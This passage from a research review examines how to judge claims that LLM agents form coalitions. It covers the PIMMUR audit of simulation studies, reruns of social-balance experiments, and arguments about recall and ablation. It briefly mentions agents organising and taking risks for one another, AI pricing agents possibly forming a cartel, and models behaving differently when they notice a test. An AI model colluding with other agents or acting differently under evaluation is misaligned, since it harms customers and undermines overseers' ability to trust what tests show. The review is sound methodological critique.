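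These figures describe a single connected event, so the 700 participants should not be counted as 700 independent decisions to support a group. METR also had to rely on AI systems that it describes as often unreliable to analyse much of the material. The incident shows that agents without assigned roles can organise and take risks for one another, but not how often they would do so under other conditions.

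## Audits that test whether the group behaviour is real

OpenAI's agents organised themselves without being asked. In most simulations, researchers write the roles, the rules and the questions, and any of these can produce the group behaviour that the study reports. Some researchers have therefore begun to audit the simulations by checking what the agents could read and rerunning experiments without the suspicious parts.

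### Six principles and 576 studies

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* covers 576 studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles that the auditors developed in a pilot review of 39 papers. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each one.

| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Negotiation | Hidden-role games | Open-ended societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
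| Profile | Agents differ in background or character | 85.4 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other, not to statistics the researcher supplies | 92.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory | Agents keep a record or state between rounds | 83.5 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not push agents towards the result | 46.7 | 52.2 | 13.3 | 37.5 |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell what the study is testing | 37.7 | 52.2 | 6.7 | 87.5 |
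| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data from people | 36.1 | 15.4 | 22.2 | 0 |

In all, 91.1 per cent of studies failed at least one principle, and only 14 studies (2.4 per cent) met all six. The percentages leave out studies that did not report the relevant details. The auditors treat the percentages as upper limits because the unreported cases probably include more failures than successes.

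To test Minimal-Control, the auditors gave six frontier models each study's instructions and aim, and asked them whether the instructions steered agents towards the expected result. On average the models flagged 50.6 per cent of the instructions, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models agreed moderately with human judgement, with an average kappa of 0.49. The auditors also found that models often wrongly flagged ordinary personality traits as steering. The estimate that half of all prompts predetermine the outcome is therefore rough.

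To test Unawareness, the same models read the instructions and tried to name the phenomenon under study, succeeding in 65.2 per cent of cases. Older models succeeded in 50.8 per cent of cases in the pilot review. The auditors take this as a sign that the problem grows as models improve, although the pilot also covered a different set of papers. The test made the task easier by telling the models to look for a replication of a social experiment, and they may not think of the experiment without that prompt while playing a role such as a shopkeeper.

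Hidden-role games did badly on both tests. Of the 15 with usable instructions, only two avoided steering and only one went unrecognised. These results would be hard to avoid, since the rules of Werewolf require some players to deceive the others, and any model that knows the game will recognise it. Most models failed to guess the purpose of seven of the eight open-ended societies with usable instructions, but these simulations have no single purpose. Models recognised every usable study in the category that contains coalition games and classic experiments on dividing money.

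The 91.1 per cent figure also depends on which studies the audit should have covered. The auditors say their principles do not apply to research that asks only how a group of machines behaves. But their screening instructions did not include a check for claims about people, so the 576 studies probably include some that did not need human data. Nearly two-thirds of the studies failed the Realism principle, and without it the overall failure rate could be noticeably lower.

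### Five experiments run again

The auditors then reran five published experiments under stricter conditions. The clearest result came from a fake-news simulation whose prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news at the end fell from 56 to 33 per cent. In a version of the telephone game, messages lost their meaning faster when the prompt no longer told agents to pass them on "as accurately as possible". Agents also followed a majority less often when they had to learn its opinion through conversation rather than from a list of answers.

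One result survived, in a simulation of a growing network where new agents choose their friends. A few agents still collected many more ties than the rest after the auditors hid everyone's popularity. For the five experiments, the auditors picked studies that had released complete code and that broke the rule on steering or the one on recognition. This is not a random sample, so the reruns cannot show how many of the 576 results would disappear.

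The remaining experiment, on social balance, is the one most relevant to coalitions.

### Why enemies of enemies make two camps

Structural balance theory goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who set it out in 1946. It concerns groups of three in which each pair are either friends or enemies, and it has four rules:

- A friend of a friend is a friend.
- A friend of an enemy is an enemy.
- An enemy of a friend is an enemy.
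- An enemy of an enemy is a friend.

If Harrow is friendly with both Calder and Weir, but those two are enemies, the group is unbalanced. According to the theory, Harrow will feel some pressure to drop one of them or reconcile the two. With +1 for friends and −1 for enemies, a group of three is balanced if

(Harrow–Calder) × (Calder–Weir) × (Weir–Harrow) = +1

When every group of three in a larger population obeys the rules, there can be at most two camps. Suppose Harrow is friendly with Calder and Moss and hostile to Weir, Fenby and Oster. Calder and Moss must be friends because both are friends with Harrow. Weir, Fenby and Oster must be friends because they share Harrow as an enemy. Calder and Moss must be hostile to those three because they are enemies of their friend. The same argument works starting from any town. If Harrow has no enemies, all six towns are friends and form a single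 camp.

In 1967 the sociologist James Davis proposed clustering balance, a looser version of structural balance. It drops the rule that an enemy's enemy must be a friend, so three towns can all be hostile to each other and a population can split into more than two camps.

### The claim that language models reach balance

*Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2024) tested social balance theory on groups of three agents. Each agent began with a positive or negative view of each of the other two, so there were six views and 64 possible starting patterns. Cisneros-Velarde ran every pattern ten times, with ten rounds in each run.

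In every round, the prompt gave an agent its view of a second agent and both agents' views of the third. The first agent then had to say whether its new view of the second would be negative or positive, and why. In another version, the prompt gave the second agent's view of the first instead of the first agent's view of the second. The agents had no role descriptions, no memory of earlier rounds and no conversations. The table shows how often groups running on Llama 3 70B ended in structural balance.

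| Word used in the prompt | Agent sees its own view of the other | Agent sees the other's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Appraisal | 100% | 54.7% |
| Opinion | 18.8% | 26.9% |

Four of the 64 possible patterns of views are balanced, so random final views would produce balance in 6 per cent of groups. Llama 3 70B did better than chance in every setting, but the smaller model Mistral did not. In two settings, 7.8 per cent of Mistral's groups ended in the looser kind of balance, the same share as among the starting patterns, so interaction had not increased balance.

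The prompts differed only in whether they used the word "appraisal" or "opinion", yet that change cut the rate from 100 to 19 per cent in one version. Ye and colleagues found that the layout of a role description had a similarly large effect. A finding that depends on the choice between near-synonyms is weak evidence of how language models treat friends and enemies in general.

It is even weaker evidence about coalitions, because in most of the balanced Llama groups all three agents were friends and nobody was left out. The main exception was the setting that used the opinion wording and showed agents their own view of the other. There, the balanced groups were spread evenly over the four possible patterns, three of which pit two agents against one. But Llama 3 70B also reached balance least often in this setting.

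Larger groups leave more room for rival camps, but Llama 3 70B rarely reached balance in them. With ten agents, it reached balance in 2 of 60 runs, and only in the looser sense. Llama 3 8B reached this looser balance in every run in some settings, so larger models do not always reach balance more often.

### What changed under stricter conditions

The PIMMUR auditors also used Llama 3 70B in groups of three, but gave each agent a name and a personality. The agents talked in pairs and as a group, and had to work out from these conversations who liked whom. Each agent then described the others in its own words, and a sentiment-analysis program classified each description as positive or negative. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent. An agent with two friends who were enemies typically remarked on the conflict and kept both friendships.

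The auditors conclude that agents in the original experiment had recognised Heider's theory and were acting it out. Their comparison does not establish this, and even the size of the fall is doubtful. They report the baseline as a share of 640 runs, but no whole number of runs out of 640 gives their more exact figure of 60.73 per cent. That figure matches the average of Cisneros-Velarde's six results for this model, which suggests that they used the average as the baseline. However, the original prompt that they print uses the word "opinion" and gives the agent's own view, and only 18.8 per cent of groups reached balance in that setting. Compared with that setting, the stricter conditions nearly doubled the rate.

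The auditors also changed several things at once, though they tested the changes in steps. Conversation alone made almost no difference. Adding personalities lowered the rate by 14 points. The figures suggest that the steps are cumulative. If so, adding the change meant to prevent recognition lowered the rate by another 12 points, and more than half of the total 26-point fall would then have come from the personalities, which do nothing to hide the theory.

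The change meant to prevent recognition also stopped agents from reading who liked whom, so an agent that wanted to side with its friend's friends could have misjudged who they were. The new way of measuring views could also lower the rate. A group counts as balanced only if all six views have the right sign, so if the sentiment program misclassified one view in ten, it would miss nearly half of the balanced groups (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53).

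Direct evidence that agents recognise Heider's theory is mixed. The auditors report that agents often cited it in their reasoning when the purpose was obvious. But when Cisneros-Velarde searched 230,400 replies from the same model, he found the phrase "social balance" in three of them and "structural balance" in none. The word "dissonance", which psychologists use for the discomfort of an unbalanced group, was more common, appearing in 13.8 per cent of replies in the setting where every group reached balance. A model can also apply a theory without naming it, so a keyword search cannot settle whether the model recognised the theory.

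The reproduction still shows that the 2024 result does not carry over to agents that have to learn about each other by talking. It does not establish whether recognition, missing information, personality or measurement caused the difference. Even the remaining 34.4 per cent may not result from Heider's rules. If each agent liked each of the others 84 per cent of the time, regardless of who else liked whom, all three members would like one another in about 35 per cent of groups.

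### Behaviour or recall

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make a more general version of the objection about recognition. A language model has probably read the research that a simulation sets out to reproduce. If its agents then behave as the research predicts, the results don't show whether they are responding to each other or repeating what they have read.

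Barrie and Törnberg audited an earlier study of the naming game, in which whole populations came to share one word. They showed the study's instructions to 14 models and asked what theory the instructions resembled, what to do after a successful match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful word. Fewer predicted that everyone would end up using the same word.

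They doubt that disguising the words would help, because models would still recognise the structure of the game. An entirely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would then have to show that it captures something of interest about people. The PIMMUR auditors suggest using models trained only on texts written before the experiments took place, so that the models could not have read about them.

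Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered the criticism of their naming game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked models whether the instructions described one opponent or a whole population, and every reply said one opponent. An agent that believed this would stick to the first word that worked, so different pairs would settle on different words and the population would never agree. The advice the models gave Barrie and Törnberg therefore cannot explain the result by itself.

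Agents also cannot use recall to predict which of two equally good words will win. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a small group of agents committed to another word could overturn an established one, and that some populations running on Llama 3.1 changed their word without any such group. Agents repeating a memorised outcome would have kept the established word. The researchers concede that other experiments are more vulnerable to recall. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, most models' responses attributed their choices to published research.

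Part of this reply also applies to coalitions. A model may have learned from its training text that groups split into camps, but if the names are arbitrary and the roles identical, that text gives no basis for predicting that A3 will side with A7 against A5. Who joins whom is therefore better evidence of interaction than the fact that camps formed. This defence fails when the names or roles already suggest who will side with whom, as with the powers of 1914.

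A better test uses a situation in which agents would act differently if they were recalling their training data than if they were responding to other agents. Chen did this for favouritism by using scripted histories, and found that agents copied their own group even when it favoured the other side. Researchers who study pacts or voting blocs need separate tests.

### Removing the proposed cause

Agents can respond to each other and still produce a pattern built into the program. In *Behavior is not enough* (2026), Muralidharan, Kwak and An argue, in Chen's summary, that claims of emergence need tests that remove the proposed mechanism. After observing a norm or a coalition, researchers have to disable what they believe produced it and see whether it still appears.

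*The Contagion Tensor* (2026) turns a similar idea into a procedure. Researchers identify any part of the program that could produce the effect by design, switch it off, and measure again with everything else the same, including the random numbers. If the effect disappears, they report it as an artifact of that part. If it survives, they report it as a candidate finding. In the paper's example, negative posts spread faster than positive ones in a simulator that contains a module for amplifying sentiment. The module alone may cause this pattern, and researchers can't rule that out until they switch it off.

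Lee's simulation of agents labelled Kappa and Tilon would suit this procedure. In a rerun, the agents would answer alliance offers themselves, instead of the program answering for them, and would never see their trust scores. Comparing the two runs would show how much of the bias came from the program.

If an effect disappears when researchers remove part of a simulation, that does not necessarily mean it was an artifact. A pact that collapses when researchers delete the agents' memories may still have been real, because agents can't keep a promise they have no record of. The same is true when researchers cut off messages between sellers who had agreed on a price. Agents need memory and messages to cooperate. Removing something exposes an artifact only if it could have produced the coalition without any interaction, as an instruction to be loyal could.

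Deleting the instruction on confirmation bias was a good test of this kind because it changed only one sentence, the one instructing the agents to produce the outcome. The social balance rerun changed several things at once, so it was not a good test.

### Which objections apply to which claims

Resemblance to human behaviour matters little for claims about AI agents, since whether a company's pricing agents will form a cartel does not depend on what human sellers would do. A population of identical agents is a flaw under the Profile principle, but it may be realistic if the company runs many copies of one model. But a lack of human data remains a serious objection to any claim that simulated parties or voters behave like real ones.

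Recall is also less damaging to claims about AI systems. An AI seller that proposes a minimum price because it has read about cartels still makes its customers pay more, and it will have the same training in deployment. What people have learned can influence them too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome theory predicts in coordination games.

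The objection still applies to claims about deployed agents. Behaviour that depends on recognising a famous experiment may not appear in ordinary office work, and a model that notices a test may behave better or worse than usual. Researchers who make such claims therefore have to show that the behaviour persists when the prompt looks like real work.

Researchers can legitimately assign a role when they want to know what agents in that role will do. The PIMMUR auditors accept this. In their example, making most agents highly selfish would spoil a general study of contributions to a public good, but would be fine in a study of how selfish people contribute. By the same reasoning, the partisan agents in *Digital Pantheon* are a reasonable way to study what three committed parties might agree on, but not whether agents become partisan without being told to.

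The objection to steering and the demand to test the proposed cause therefore still apply whenever a study claims that a coalition arose from interaction, whether the agents are models of people or are studied as AI systems. Neither reply answers them, because an instruction to cooperate explains cooperation equally well in both cases. A researcher can avoid them only by making a smaller claim, for example that agents with these instructions and this role formed a coalition under these rules.

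### A checklist for reports of coalition formation

1. Decide whether the claim is about AI agents or about people. If it is about people, look for a comparison with human data that the model is unlikely to have read.
2. Read the agents' prompts for instructions, rewards or role descriptions that already favour the coalition. If the researchers have not published the prompts, treat any claim of emergence as unproven.
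3. Check that the coalition left somebody out, and that its members gave something up for each other. Friendly messages are not enough.
4. Count independent runs, not agents or messages, and compare the result with what chance or general friendliness would produce.
5. See whether the coalition still formed with another wording and another underlying model.
6. Find out which suspected cause the researchers removed, and whether they changed anything else at the same time.
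7. Ask whether a model could have predicted the result from its reading. The best evidence comes from a scenario in which the facts point to different allies from the ones in the textbook.
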